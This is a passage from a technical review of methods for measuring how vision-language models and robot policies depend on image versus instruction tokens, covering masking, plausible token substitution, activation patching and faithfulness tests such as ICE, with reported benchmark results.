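PAPO applies its extra term to every token. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning*, instead use visual dependency to decide which tokens to train on. They measured visual dependency in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses to mathematics questions that rely heavily on diagrams. Most tokens had low scores, and the few with very high scores were often numbers, geometric terms and logical connectives.

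The VPPO method uses the dependency scores in two ways. It updates the model only on the 40% of tokens with the highest dependency in each response. It also multiplies each response's advantage by a factor that is 0.9 for the response with the lowest average dependency in the batch and increases with average dependency. The factor applies to penalties as well as rewards, so a wrong response with high dependency is penalized more.

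VPPO raised average accuracy from DAPO's 55.0% to 57.5% with the 7B model, and from 63.5% to 64.6% with a 32B model. Both methods included a small penalty on uncertain predictions, so the 7B comparison avoids the problem with PAPO's largest gain. The researchers also tested whether an arbitrary selection of tokens would help. The table shows the 7B model's results without the advantage adjustment.

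| Tokens used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All (DAPO) | 55.0% |
| 40% at random | 54.8% |
| 40% with the most uncertain predictions | 55.7% |
| 40% with the highest visual dependency | 57.1% |

Training on a random 40% of tokens did not help, so the gain does not come from using fewer tokens, and the dependency scores must contain information useful for training. Selecting tokens by uncertainty gives a different set. For example, the model may assign a very high probability to "25" when the number appears in a diagram, even though it could not have predicted it without the picture.

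### A few tokens hold most of the score

Cho, Park and Park (2026), in *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, measured how concentrated visual dependency is by removing the entire image. They used responses to problems from Geometry3K, a set of geometry questions with diagrams, and selected the 3% of reasoning tokens with the highest dependency scores in each response, rounding up. The selected tokens made up 3.2% of all tokens (33,180 of 1,050,423) but held 74.1% of the total dependency score. On average, a selected token scored about 88 times as high as an unselected one.

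The remaining 97% of the reasoning may still depend on the picture indirectly, because later tokens can reuse a fact such as "AB = 6" that the response has already stated. The concentration also depends on the score used, since a few very large values can dominate a sum.

The researchers then checked whether predictions of the selected tokens depend on particular visual facts. They kept the responses fixed, left out the image and gave the model written answers to simple questions about the diagram, such as the length marked on a line. In a second version, they made these answers wrong, for example by swapping "yes" and "no" or changing a whole number by 1. The predictions changed over 17 times as much at the selected tokens as at the rest. In 239 of 282 problems, the selected tokens were more probable with the original answers than with the wrong ones.

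This is better evidence than the concentration alone, because the second test changes the information the model gets about the diagram instead of only removing it. The evidence is still indirect, since the selection favours tokens that the model can't predict from the question and earlier words, and the model's predictions for such tokens may change a lot with any new information about the diagram.

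### PRPO's objection

A token can have high visual dependency because its prediction is unstable. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, tested for this by comparing two changes to each image. The strong change blacks out much of the image and gives the usual score $S_t$. The weak change adds a tiny amount of random noise to the pixels, which leaves the image's meaning intact, and gives a second score $S'_t$.

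In Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses to mathematics questions, most tokens had low scores for both the black mask and the noise. A smaller group reacted strongly to the mask but little to the noise, as expected of words that depend on visible content. A substantial group, which the researchers call brittle anchors, reacted about as strongly to the noise as to the mask. Training on these tokens because of their high $S_t$ could reinforce reactions to meaningless pixel changes.

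PRPO corrects for this with a score called robust visual dependency:

$$\text{RVD}_t = S_t \cdot \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{S'_t}{S_t + \eta}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If we ignore $\eta$, the formula reduces to $S_t - S'_t$, or zero if the noise has the larger effect. A token with $S_t = 0.8$ and $S'_t = 0.1$ keeps a score of 0.7, whereas one with $S_t = 0.8$ and $S'_t = 0.75$ keeps only 0.05.

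The correction removes instability under small changes, but black squares are a large and unfamiliar change. A prediction could be stable under faint noise and still change because of the squares themselves, as when image classifiers labeled masked photographs as crossword puzzles. The corrected score would still include that effect.

With the 3B model, PRPO reached an average accuracy of 54.0%, compared with 52.1% for VPPO and 51.7% for the DAPO version of PAPO. But PRPO also replaces VPPO's cut-off with a smooth curve that gives every token some weight, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 1.9-point gain over VPPO comes from the corrected score.

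### Better training is not a better measurement

These papers support the claims that a signal from masked images improves training and that the signal correctly measures how much each token relies on the image. They test the first claim much more thoroughly than the second.

Even the first claim depends on the conditions. Cho and colleagues retrained the earlier methods on Geometry3K alone, for one pass through about 2,100 problems. With the 3B model, GRPO averaged 35.2%, VPPO 35.4% and PAPO 35.5%. With the 7B model, VPPO matched GRPO at 42.0%, and PAPO fell to 41.1%. These results suggest that the earlier gains don't always occur, but they don't refute them, because the training run was much smaller than the original ones and the researchers were comparing these methods with their own.

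The scores may be wrong even when training improves. VPPO's token filter uses only the order of the scores within a response. Squaring every score would change the estimates of how much each token relies on the image, but the filter would still select the same 40% of tokens, so that part of the training would be identical. The filter can also help when many tokens are ranked wrongly, provided it selects useful tokens more often than chance.

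Part of the benefit of PAPO's added training term may have little to do with reading images, at least for the smaller of the two models tested. Wang and colleagues gave their models text-only exam questions with pictures of random noise, to check whether PAPO had made them depend on irrelevant images. It had not noticeably done so. But the 3B model scored 40.7% after PAPO and 39.3% after GRPO, even though the pictures contained nothing to perceive. The 7B model showed no such gain.

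A token's dependency score partly measures how easily a random mask hides the evidence for that token. A 60% mask almost never hides all of a large cup, so the word "blue" could score near zero even if the model took the colour entirely from the picture. A one-digit label is hidden in 60% of draws, so the token that states it will often score high. This bias may be useful in training, if models most need to improve on small details, but it understates reliance on anything large or repeated.

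*Not All Tokens See Equally* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about the measurement by comparing dependency scores with what the words say. The study removed the image instead of masking patches. GPT-5 labelled which words in mathematical responses could not be inferred without the diagram, and these words had higher average dependency than the others. In image captions, words for objects in the picture scored higher on average than words for objects the model had made up. Both results support the measure as a rough guide, but group averages do not show that any one token's score is right.

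A token can depend heavily on the image even when the model misreads it. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation*, analysed 12,800 responses by Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 100 questions, using random masks at the same 60% rate. In correct responses, the model was more certain of tokens with higher visual dependency, but in incorrect ones it stayed uncertain even where dependency was high. Zhang and Liao interpret this as the model using the image without getting the information it needs.

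This fits with invented objects in captions getting lower scores, because a model can make mistakes either by ignoring a picture or by misreading it. If it reads a blurred 6 as an 8, the image has strongly influenced the output, so a high influence score is correct. PAPO's extra term would still reward that influence, because it does not check whether the model read the digit correctly. Changing the printed 6 to another digit and checking whether the response changes to match would test the model's reading more directly than measuring a rise in benchmark accuracy.

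## Replacing tokens with plausible alternatives

An experimenter can replace part of the input with content that could occur in a normal input, instead of leaving a blank. For example, a printed 6 might become another digit, or "Name the cup that is not red" might become "Name the cup that is not blue". The new request is as ordinary as the old one, so if the answer changes, distribution shift is an unlikely explanation.

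### Absent, or something else instead

Masking "red" shows what the model does when the colour to exclude is missing from the input. Replacing "red" with "blue" shows what it does when it has to exclude a different colour. The results depend on the substitute, as these invented figures show.

| In place of "red" | What the instruction now asks | Probability of "blue" | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
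| red (original) | For the blue cup | 0.90 | 0 |
| a placeholder | Unclear | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| crimson | For the blue cup | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| green | For either cup | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| blue | For the red cup | 0.05 | 2.89 |

"Crimson", "green" and "blue" are all plausible replacements for "red" in this position, but "red" seems to have almost no influence when the substitute is "crimson" and a very large influence when it is "blue". Each score is a valid comparison between "red" and one particular alternative, so it means little unless the experimenter also reports the substitute.

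Besides keeping the input normal, replacement lets the experimenter check whether the model followed the new word. For example, "Name the cup that is not blue" has a correct answer, so the experimenter can check whether the model now answers "red". If the model described the table instead, the probability of "blue" would fall just as far, but the model would have reacted to the new word without following it. Replacing the word with a blank usually doesn't allow this check.

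Replacing tokens with plausible alternatives reduces distribution shift but doesn't always remove it, because a normal sentence can still be odd for the picture it accompanies. For example, people seldom ask for "the cup that is not green" when neither cup is green.

### Averaging over many substitutes

To depend less on one substitute, an experimenter can draw $R$ of them, $u_1, \dots, u_R$, and average the drops:

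$$\bar{D}_j = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \Big[ \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_{j \leftarrow u_r}) \Big],$$

where $x_{j \leftarrow u_r}$ is the input with token $j$ replaced by $u_r$. Suppose a list of ten colours contains "crimson", "blue" and eight others that behave like "green". The average drop is 0.80. With a list limited to other colours in the picture, only "blue" would remain, and the average would be 2.89. Averaging therefore replaces the choice of a word with the choice of a list.

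The result also depends on whether the experimenter averages the drops or the probabilities. Averaging the drops gives the typical effect of a swap. The mean probability of "blue" over the ten colours is 0.477, which corresponds to a drop of only 0.63. If the list reflects how likely each word is in that position, this mean approximates the model's prediction when the word is unknown, so the corresponding drop estimates the effect of the word's absence.

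Averaging over substitutes can take many runs. The experimenter can try all ten colours, but would have to sample from a list of thousands. If the drops on a longer list varied as much as they do here, the average would need about 50 random substitutes per word to reach a standard error of 0.1. Scoring all seven words of the instruction would then take about 350 runs, compared with seven for a placeholder. Hase and colleagues faced the same problem when they averaged over likely words.

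### Swapping words of the same kind

Much of the argument for replacing words comes from work on activation patching, a technique for finding which parts of a model carry a piece of information. An experimenter runs the model on a clean input and a corrupted one, copies an internal vector from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measures how much this restores the original answer.

One way to corrupt the input is to add random Gaussian noise to the token embeddings. Another is symmetric token replacement, which swaps key tokens for the same number of related ones, so the other tokens keep their positions. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) cites Zhang and Nanda's finding that noise can produce illusory patching results. Zhang and Nanda recommend symmetric token replacement because it keeps the corrupted input within the model's usual range.

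Adding noise has a similar problem to using blanks. A noisy vector for "red" lacks the colour and is also unlike any vector the model normally processes. If copying in a clean vector restores the answer, it may have done so by bringing back the colour or just by removing the unusual vector. Replacing "red" with "blue" makes the corrupted run an ordinary run on a different request, so the second explanation is less likely.

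Golovanevsky and colleagues used this method on multiple-choice questions about pictures, such as whether a person feels happy or angry. They replaced both options with wrong ones from another question that had the same number of tokens. The new question reads normally but no longer offers the correct answer. If "happy" becomes less likely, that may be because the word is no longer among the choices, regardless of how the model interprets the face.

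*MCD* takes substitutes for content tokens from real prompts and leaves template tokens unchanged. It randomly pairs each training prompt with another that has the same layout. Each content token then has a donor, a token from the second prompt that matches it in properties such as its role or its position in the image.

Finding the tokens that matter takes two steps. First, the researchers set every content token to the same random blend of original and donor, and use gradients to estimate which originals would most increase the probability of the model's fixed response. They select a set fraction of the tokens as evidence. Then they test the selection with complete replacements, in one run replacing everything except the evidence and in another replacing only the evidence. They measure each change in the output with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence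 that cannot exceed a fixed limit:

$$c = d_{\text{evidence removed}} - d_{\text{evidence kept}} .$$

A large positive $c$ means that the evidence preserves the response when everything else changes, and that replacing the evidence alters the response. The smaller model learns to imitate this behaviour only on the examples with the highest positive values of $c$.

Replacing a token with one from another prompt avoids a blank but can still produce a nonsensical request. Suppose the original prompt is "Name the cup that is not red", the donor prompt is "Find the dog that is near water", and tokens are matched by word order. Replacing "not" gives "Name the cup that is near red", and replacing "red" gives "Name the cup that is not water". The researchers also use the same donor for each prompt throughout training, so a token's score may reflect an unlucky match. The smaller models gained an average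 of 7.23 points across seven benchmarks, 4.68 more than with ordinary distillation, but this supports the training method more than it supports any single token's score.

### Swapping what a picture shows

Replacing one thing in a picture is harder than replacing a word in a sentence, because photographs are not made of interchangeable units. Golovanevsky and colleagues look for semantic image pairs, which are two existing photographs that differ in one labelled property. In one pair, the first photograph shows a puppy lying on grass and the second shows a goat doing the same. Other pairs show the same kind of object in different states, or faces with different expressions.

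The photographs differ in more ways than their labels, which match in all but one respect. The goat may be larger than the puppy, face another way and lie on different grass. The researchers acknowledge that backgrounds vary and argue that image encoders cope well with small changes in context. That would make the background less of a problem, but it doesn't show that the animal alone caused a given change in the output.

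They compared image pairs with Gaussian noise in two vision-language models, BLIP and LLaVA. Activation patching identified the early and middle layers as important when they used image pairs, but only the last layer when they used noise. They consider the image pairs more reliable because the results resemble those from swapped words and agree with earlier studies of language models. This support is reasonable but indirect, since nobody knows independently which layers should matter.

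The size of the swap also affects comparisons between image and text. In BLIP, restoring single attention heads changed the model's preference for the right option by up to 20% after image swaps and by 6% after text swaps. Golovanevsky and colleagues take this to suggest that BLIP relies more on the image. But turning a puppy into a goat and offering two unrelated options are changes with no common scale, so the comparison has the same weakness as a modality share based on two masking operators.

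An image generator can make the second picture from the first, which keeps more of the scene. The same researchers used Stable Diffusion to move a man from sand to a chair, for example, and found similar patterns in the layers. The generator sometimes added flaws, such as extra fingers.

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) argue in *V-SEAM* that retrieved pairs and generated pictures can both unintentionally change the background or the main object, so their method edits only the region that a question concerns. For a question such as "Is the object red?", GPT-4o suggests another colour, a segmentation tool outlines the object, and an editing tool repaints it. The method can also replace one object with another or change how two objects relate. The researchers checked the edited images by hand and discarded about 10% because the edit had failed or spread beyond the region.

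They then kept only the cases in which the model answered correctly on the original image and changed its answer on the edited one. This suits their purpose of tracing where LLaVA and InstructBLIP process a decisive visual fact, but the remaining cases are unsuitable for measuring how much the models use the image in general. If 40 of 100 edits left the answer unchanged, those 40 would be dropped, and every remaining example would show a strong effect.

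Yes-or-no questions also make it hard to tell a successful edit from a failed one. If the editing tool turns a red cup green, the correct answer to "Is the cup red?" is "no", but the model is also likely to answer "no" if the tool smears the cup beyond recognition. Asking what colour the cup is would separate the two cases, because the model should answer "green" only if it detects the new colour.

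Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, used open questions of this kind. They recoloured objects in photographs to contradict the noun, such as a purple banana, and asked six vision-language models what colour the object was. When the images were clear, the models gave the colour shown 64 to 79% of the time.

They also changed the question from "What color is the object inside the box?" to one that named the banana. The correct answer stays the same, but the new wording brings in the expectation that bananas are yellow. For bananas and stop signs, naming the object lowered the probability of the colour shown in the image by 0.04 to 0.09. For objects without a typical colour, naming the object raised that probability by up to 0.09, so longer or more specific wording alone doesn't explain the drop. Blanking out the banana could not have shown this effect,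 because "yellow" is a sensible guess when the colour is hidden.

### References chosen by a search

Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, use a search to find the substitutes, whereas the experimenters in the studies so far chose them in advance. Their method explains models that classify an image and a text together. One diffusion model proposes changes to the image, and another to lines or sentences of the text. The search favours changes that make the original prediction less likely. It accepts an image-text pair, called a reference, only if the prediction changes and the new prediction holds when the image is repeatedly reconstructed with fresh noise.

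The method then combines original and reference inputs and measures the log-odds of the original prediction, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, for each combination. Starting from the complete reference, the image's contribution $\Phi_I$ is the rise in log-odds when only the original image is restored, and the text's contribution $\Phi_T$ is the rise when only the original text is restored. Restoring both may raise the log-odds by more or less than these two amounts together, and the difference is the interaction:

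$$\Phi_{IT} = \text{total rise} - \Phi_I - \Phi_T .$$

Ordinary Shapley values would give half of $\Phi_{IT}$ to each modality. Keeping this term separate shows how much of the prediction depends on having both original inputs together.

The cup question shows how much the result depends on the reference. Suppose the original probability of "blue" is 0.90 (log-odds 2.20) and falls to 0.05 (log-odds −2.94) whenever the instruction asks for the red cup or the picture contains no blue cup.

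| Reference | Image | Text | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction asks for the red cup, same picture | 0 | 5.14 | 0 |
| Blue cup painted green, same instruction | 5.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Both changes | 0 | 0 | 5.14 |

All three references change the prediction. Although the model behaves identically in each case, the method attributes the influence entirely to the text, the image or their interaction, depending on which reference the search finds. The method accepts all three because it doesn't require a reference to change both inputs.

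Hasić and colleagues state that the contributions depend on how the search proposes, limits and selects its references. They also note that the classifier's scores guide both the proposal and the selection of text references, but only the selection of image references. To reduce dependence on a single reference, they average the log-odds over several, favouring small edits and varied texts. Each additional reference requires a successful search and the runs that combine it with the original.

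The method worked well in tests where the researchers knew the right answer. They trained classifiers to rely on either a coloured digit or a number in the text, and the method identified the dominant input in every case tested. It also located most of the area of the visual shortcuts they had planted in training images, such as a hospital marker on X-rays. Each of these tests has one clear cause, so they provide less evidence about questions like the cup question, which need both the image and the instruction.

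### Changing a robot's instructions by degrees

Models that control robots, called robot policies, allow a more demanding test. An experimenter can change the instruction from "pick up the ketchup" to "pick up the milk" and see which object the robot picks up. Most of the studies below use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with suites of ten tasks each.

Experimenters can change an instruction to different degrees, and the changes test different things.

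| Change | What remains | What a change in behaviour suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym or paraphrase | The same request | Sensitivity to wording |
| Another visible object, or the opposite direction | A different request that the robot can carry out | Sensitivity to content |
| An object that isn't there | The form of a request, which the robot cannot carry out | Use of the object's name, or confusion over an odd one |
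| An unrelated sentence, gibberish or nothing | No usable request | Reliance on having a sensible instruction at all |

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared five changes to the instructions given to the policies $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7. They replaced words with synonyms, more general terms ("fruit" for "apple"), opposite directions or the names of objects absent from every scene, or they removed the instruction entirely. They sampled 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations of ten long LIBERO tasks and used patching to estimate how much each change affected the predicted movement.

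Reversing directions in the instruction had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both policies. In GR00T N1.7, replacing an object's name with that of an absent object had almost the same effect as replacing it with a synonym. This is surprising if the policy uses the name to find the object, because a synonym preserves the request, while naming an absent object makes it impossible to carry out. An empty instruction had the strongest effect in GR00T N1.7's late layers.

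These are changes in prediction error, not success rates, since no robot carried out the altered instructions. The error also measures how far each prediction is from the original demonstration, even when the instruction has changed. If the instruction changes from the left plate to the right one, a policy that correctly turns right moves away from the demonstration, as might a policy that fails to follow the new instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore claim that language influences the movement, but not that the policies understand it.

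The results for $\pi_{0.5}$ call for more caution than those for GR00T N1.7. Most of the estimates come from attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching with far fewer runs. When the researchers ran full activation patching on some layers, the two methods' estimates had a correlation of 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for $\pi_{0.5}$. For reversed directions in $\pi_{0.5}$, the two estimates of the effect had opposite signs.

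In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured task success instead. They tested the same two policies and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. In one condition, they replaced the object words with random nouns, so an instruction might tell the robot to pick up a volcano and place it in a trophy. In the other, they replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence. The table gives the percentage success rate on the original task with the original instruction, random nouns and a random sentence, in that order. RoboTwin 2.0 is a benchmark for two-armed robots.

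| Tasks | $\pi_{0.5}$ | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 98.8 / 99.0 / 66.4 | 97.7 / 96.6 / 53.2 | 98.2 / 73.6 / 37.4 | 98.5 / 90.4 / 75.2 |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.2 / 96.6 / 64.9 | 98.5 / 94.4 / 52.8 | 100.0 / 92.6 / 87.0 | 99.6 / 83.4 / 49.2 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.0 / 81.5 / 11.7 | 97.5 / 75.2 / 4.0 | 97.0 / 49.0 / 4.8 | 97.2 / 61.4 / 12.0 |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4 / 94.2 / 78.6 | 94.4 / 87.4 / 59.6 | 95.2 / 82.2 / 47.6 | 98.5 / 89.6 / 79.8 |
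| RoboTwin 2.0, standard scenes | 72.8 / 60.3 / 48.9 | 69.5 / 58.2 / 48.4 | 91.9 / 81.6 / 51.0 | 92.9 / 82.6 / 59.6 |

Random sentences lower success more than random nouns in every row. In LIBERO-Object, random sentences lower $\pi_{0.5}$'s success by a third, while random nouns lower it by less than two points. The policy therefore hardly needs the names of the objects, but it does seem to need something that looks like its usual instruction. An experimenter who used only random sentences would miss this distinction and conclude that the policy depends heavily on the instruction.

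The random sentences do not isolate that need perfectly. Four of the ten templates are themselves requests, such as finding one thing and bringing it to another, and the other six describe a situation. The damage may therefore come partly from a competing request and partly from the lack of any request. Replacing only the nouns with random ones also leaves the verbs in place. In LIBERO-Goal, where one task is to turn on the stove, "turn on" may identify the task even after "stove" is replaced with "cloud".

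### When an unchanged action says little

In LIBERO-Object, each target comes with its own set of surrounding objects, so the scene already identifies the task. A policy can learn to recognise the arrangement and take the usual object, which may be why the robot picked up the ketchup even when told to pick up a volcano. The instruction adds no information in these scenes, so replacing its nouns is a weak test of whether the policy could follow them.

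In LIBERO-Goal, by contrast, all ten tasks share one scene, and only the instruction differs between them. Xie and Alanwar tested OpenVLA-OFT, another robot policy, on both suites. They kept the scene fixed, gave the policy the instruction for a different task that was possible in that scene, and checked which task it completed.

In LIBERO-Goal, the policy completed the newly requested task in 97% of trials with either the standard sentence or a paraphrase, so it followed the instruction's content and was barely affected by its wording. The rate was 74% with only the content words left, and 10 to 13% with gibberish or no text. In the gibberish and no-text trials, the policy carried out one default task each time, which was sometimes the requested one. The low scores for random sentences in the LIBERO-Goal row above are also close to or below the 10% that a policy would get by always doing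 the same one of ten tasks.

In LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT completed the newly requested task in at most 1% of trials and the scene's usual task in 97 to 100%. Replacing the instruction with gibberish made no difference. One policy trained on all the suites showed the same contrast between them, so the contrast doesn't come from comparing separately trained models. Xie and Alanwar also cite an earlier robustness study in which the policy kept most of its success in LIBERO-Object when the instruction was removed, but lost most of it in LIBERO-Goal. A single score for "sensitivity to instructions" would hide the fact that the same policy is highly sensitive in one kind of scene and insensitive in another.

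Asking for another visible object is more informative than asking for an absent one, because the robot can show which object it chose. Jiang and colleagues did this in LIBERO-Object and in six real scenes.

| Setting and policy | Completed with the requested object | Completed with the original object |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| LIBERO-Object, GR00T N1.7 | 0.5% | 90.9% |
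| LIBERO-Object, FastWAM | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| LIBERO-Object, LingBot-VA | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| Real scenes, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| Real scenes, GR00T N1.7 | 3.3% | 90.8% |

The policies mostly failed to follow the instruction and took the object that the scene normally calls for, even though the requested object was visible and within reach. Naming a visible object did affect $\pi_{0.5}$'s behaviour, though usually not enough to redirect it successfully. This effect did not show up with random nouns. In LIBERO-Object, $\pi_{0.5}$ still completed the original task 96.6% of the time when told to fetch something absent, but only 69.5% of the time when told to fetch something else in view.

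Xie and Alanwar found a weaker influence from the scene in the same suite. Their version of $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the requested task in 28% of trials, the usual one in 30% and neither in 42%. Differences in the trained models or in the chosen swaps may explain the gap from Jiang's figures, so neither pair of numbers describes $\pi_{0.5}$ in general. A change in behaviour also doesn't mean the policy followed the new instruction. Measuring only how often it abandoned the original task would give a success rate of 70% instead of 28%.

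An unchanged action doesn't prove that the instruction had no effect on the computation either. Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of the instruction tokens in $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7, and could identify the newly requested object almost perfectly. The movements they decoded from intermediate layers in all four policies also shifted, least when the new instruction named an absent object, more when it named a visible one and most when it was a random sentence. The new instruction therefore affected the computation but rarely decided which object the robot took. This fits the attention-blocking experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which the direct route from the instruction drew the robot towards an object's old location.

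Even when a scene identifies the task, it does not always determine the action. Xie and Alanwar trained a policy on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square in the corner of every image, using a different colour for each task, so that the square alone was enough to identify the task. Yet when the square and the instruction disagreed, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy trained with squares did the task that the square indicated in only 7 to 8% of trials. The researchers think that this policy never learned the colour code because the language abilities it had from earlier training were sufficient. An experimenter therefore has to change a visual cue to find out whether a policy uses it.

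### Changing the image under a fixed instruction

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, reversed the test by keeping the instruction and changing the image. They trained a policy on short movements, each in a single direction, such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left. They gave it the usual image, no image, an image from the same scene that did not belong to the instruction, or an image from a movement in the opposite direction. For each condition, they counted how many of 100 predicted movements went in the instructed direction.

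| Image | Movements in the instructed direction | Average agreement with the demonstrated direction (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 98 | 0.95 |
| None | 63 | 0.16 |
| Mismatched | 66 | 0.37 |
| Conflicting | 35 | 0.03 |

With the usual image, the policy seems to follow the instruction almost perfectly. Without an image, it does only somewhat better than the 50 expected from guessing. That result alone could mean that the image normally supplies the direction, or that the policy doesn't work properly when the image is missing. The count is nearly the same with the mismatched image, which is an ordinary picture, so the second explanation is less likely. The lower agreement score without an image suggests that the missing image still caused some extra disruption.

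The conflicting image helps distinguish a policy that has lost a cue from one that is following a wrong cue. If the policy had only become uncertain, about half of its movements would still go in the instructed direction. Guessing would produce 35 or fewer such movements out of 100 only about 0.2% of the time, if the cases are independent. The picture must therefore have influenced the policy to move against the instruction in some cases.

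Lin and colleagues see this as a sign that standard training does not make movement depend strongly on language. Their evidence comes from one policy with about a billion parameters, trained specially for this test. Its training data also made the shortcut easy to learn, because the image and the instruction always indicated the same direction.

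## Comparison masks and the design of a sound test

If masking "not" and "red" makes the answer "blue" less likely, part of the drop may come from the placeholders. An experimenter can estimate that part with a comparison mask, a second mask of the same size and kind that covers other tokens. Both masks add the same number of placeholders, so the difference between their effects should depend mainly on which tokens they hide. Unlike calibration or retraining, this method leaves the model and its outputs unchanged.

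Several experiments described above used comparison masks informally. For example, Zhu and colleagues masked the same number of random words, and Kang and colleagues blocked the same number of random image tokens.

### ICE and its fifty random sets

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, turned the comparison into a statistical test of explanation methods that rank the tokens of a text by importance. The test keeps the top-ranked 20% of tokens, deletes or replaces all the others, and measures how much of the original prediction survives. It therefore measures sufficiency. The score is called normalized score retention:

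$$\text{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score of the model's prediction for the full text, $s(x_r)$ is its score when only the chosen tokens $r$ remain, and $s(\varnothing)$ is its score when the model receives the instruction with no text. An NSR of 1 means the chosen tokens preserve the full-text score, and 0 means they do no better than an empty text.

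In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive-sentiment score of 0.78 and gives empty text a score of 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so the NSR is $(0.72 - 0.50)/(0.78 - 0.50) = 0.22/0.28 \approx 0.79$.

That number means little until we know how well other words would do. The test therefore draws 50 random sets with the same number of tokens and computes the NSR of each. The win rate is the share of random sets that score lower than the chosen one, and the p-value is

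$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets that score at least as high}}{50 + 1} .$$

If the chosen words beat 46 of the 50 sets, the win rate is 92% and $p = 5/51 \approx 0.10$. Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60%, weakly faithful from 55 to 60%, near-random from 50 to 55%, and anti-faithful below 50%.

The p-value for a single text is coarse, because 50 sets cannot give a value below $1/51$, or about 0.02. The researchers also correct for testing many texts at once, using a procedure that limits the expected share of false positives to 10%. In a group of 500 texts, at least 99 results would have to pass that correction together for any to pass. The researchers mainly report the win rate.

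### The verdict depends on the operator

Basu and Chakraborty ran the test with two operators. Deletion reduces the example to "gorgeous seductive". Retrieval infill replaces the other tokens with tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding tokens that indicate a label. The result might be "gorgeous a seductive an", which preserves the length of the example but not its grammar.

The experiments covered seven text-only language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and used short and long film reviews, sentence pairs and news topics. One set of explanations ranked tokens by attention and the other by gradients. The table shows some of the win rates for attention.

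| Model and texts | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-2, short reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |

For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, the same ranking is faithful with one operator and worse than random with the other. Ranking by gradients gave 83.7% with deletion and 83.4% with infill for that model, so the operator's effect also depends on which tokens remain. A 44-point gap was exceptional. On short texts, the median gap was 1.7 points, and changing the operator moved 5 of the 28 attention results across the 55% threshold.

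With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and ranking method had win rates below 50%. Gradients accounted for 14 of them, often because they ranked an opening word such as "a" highest. But nine of the 18 win rates were between 45 and 50%, and the published confidence intervals for other results extend up to 5.5 points either way. About half of these rankings may therefore be no worse than random.

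A smaller test with GPT-2 and 100 short reviews compared deletion with two kinds of mask token.

| Operator | Win rate, attention | Win rate, gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 59.8% | 52.8% |
| Unknown-word token | 12.9% | 22.0% |
| Pad token | 13.4% | 21.6% |

Basu and Chakraborty attribute the low rates to degenerate outputs, and they use no mask tokens in their main tests of language models. But the random sets left just as many mask tokens in the input. If matching the number had cancelled out GPT-2's reaction to mask tokens, even a useless ranking would have beaten the random sets about half the time. Probably either the reaction depended on the positions of the visible tokens, or many sets tied, and the win rate counts ties as losses. Matching the number of masked tokens therefore did not make the operator harmless.

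### Disagreement with ERASER

ERASER, a 2020 benchmark, established two widely used scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, neither of which has a random baseline. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) defines both as a fall in the prediction's probability. Comprehensiveness corresponds to necessity and should be high, while sufficiency should be low.

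Basu and Chakraborty compared ICE's verdicts with ERASER-style scores in 120 cases, combining ten large commercial and open models, six tasks and both scores. The cases tested whole steps of written reasoning rather than tokens. The verdicts differed in 53 cases, and in 49 of those the ERASER-style score was favourable while ICE's verdict was not. For example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 on a set of commonsense questions but a win rate of 19%, because removing random steps damaged the answer badly too, not only removing the chosen ones.

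The number of disagreements depends on the researchers' cut-offs of 0.5 for the ERASER-style scores and 55% for the win rate. Raw scores in the disputed cases were typically between 0.65 and 0.99, so a stricter cut-off would probably have produced fewer disagreements. At any cut-off, a large drop is not evidence that the chosen steps matter more than others if random steps cause the same drop.

The ICE paper acknowledges several limits. Using 50 random sets multiplies the computation by 50, and the paper does not validate the token-level test on models above 8 billion parameters. Infill may leave some useful content in the text. Averaging attention over all layers and heads may hide better rankings. The test also measures behaviour without explaining the mechanism behind it.

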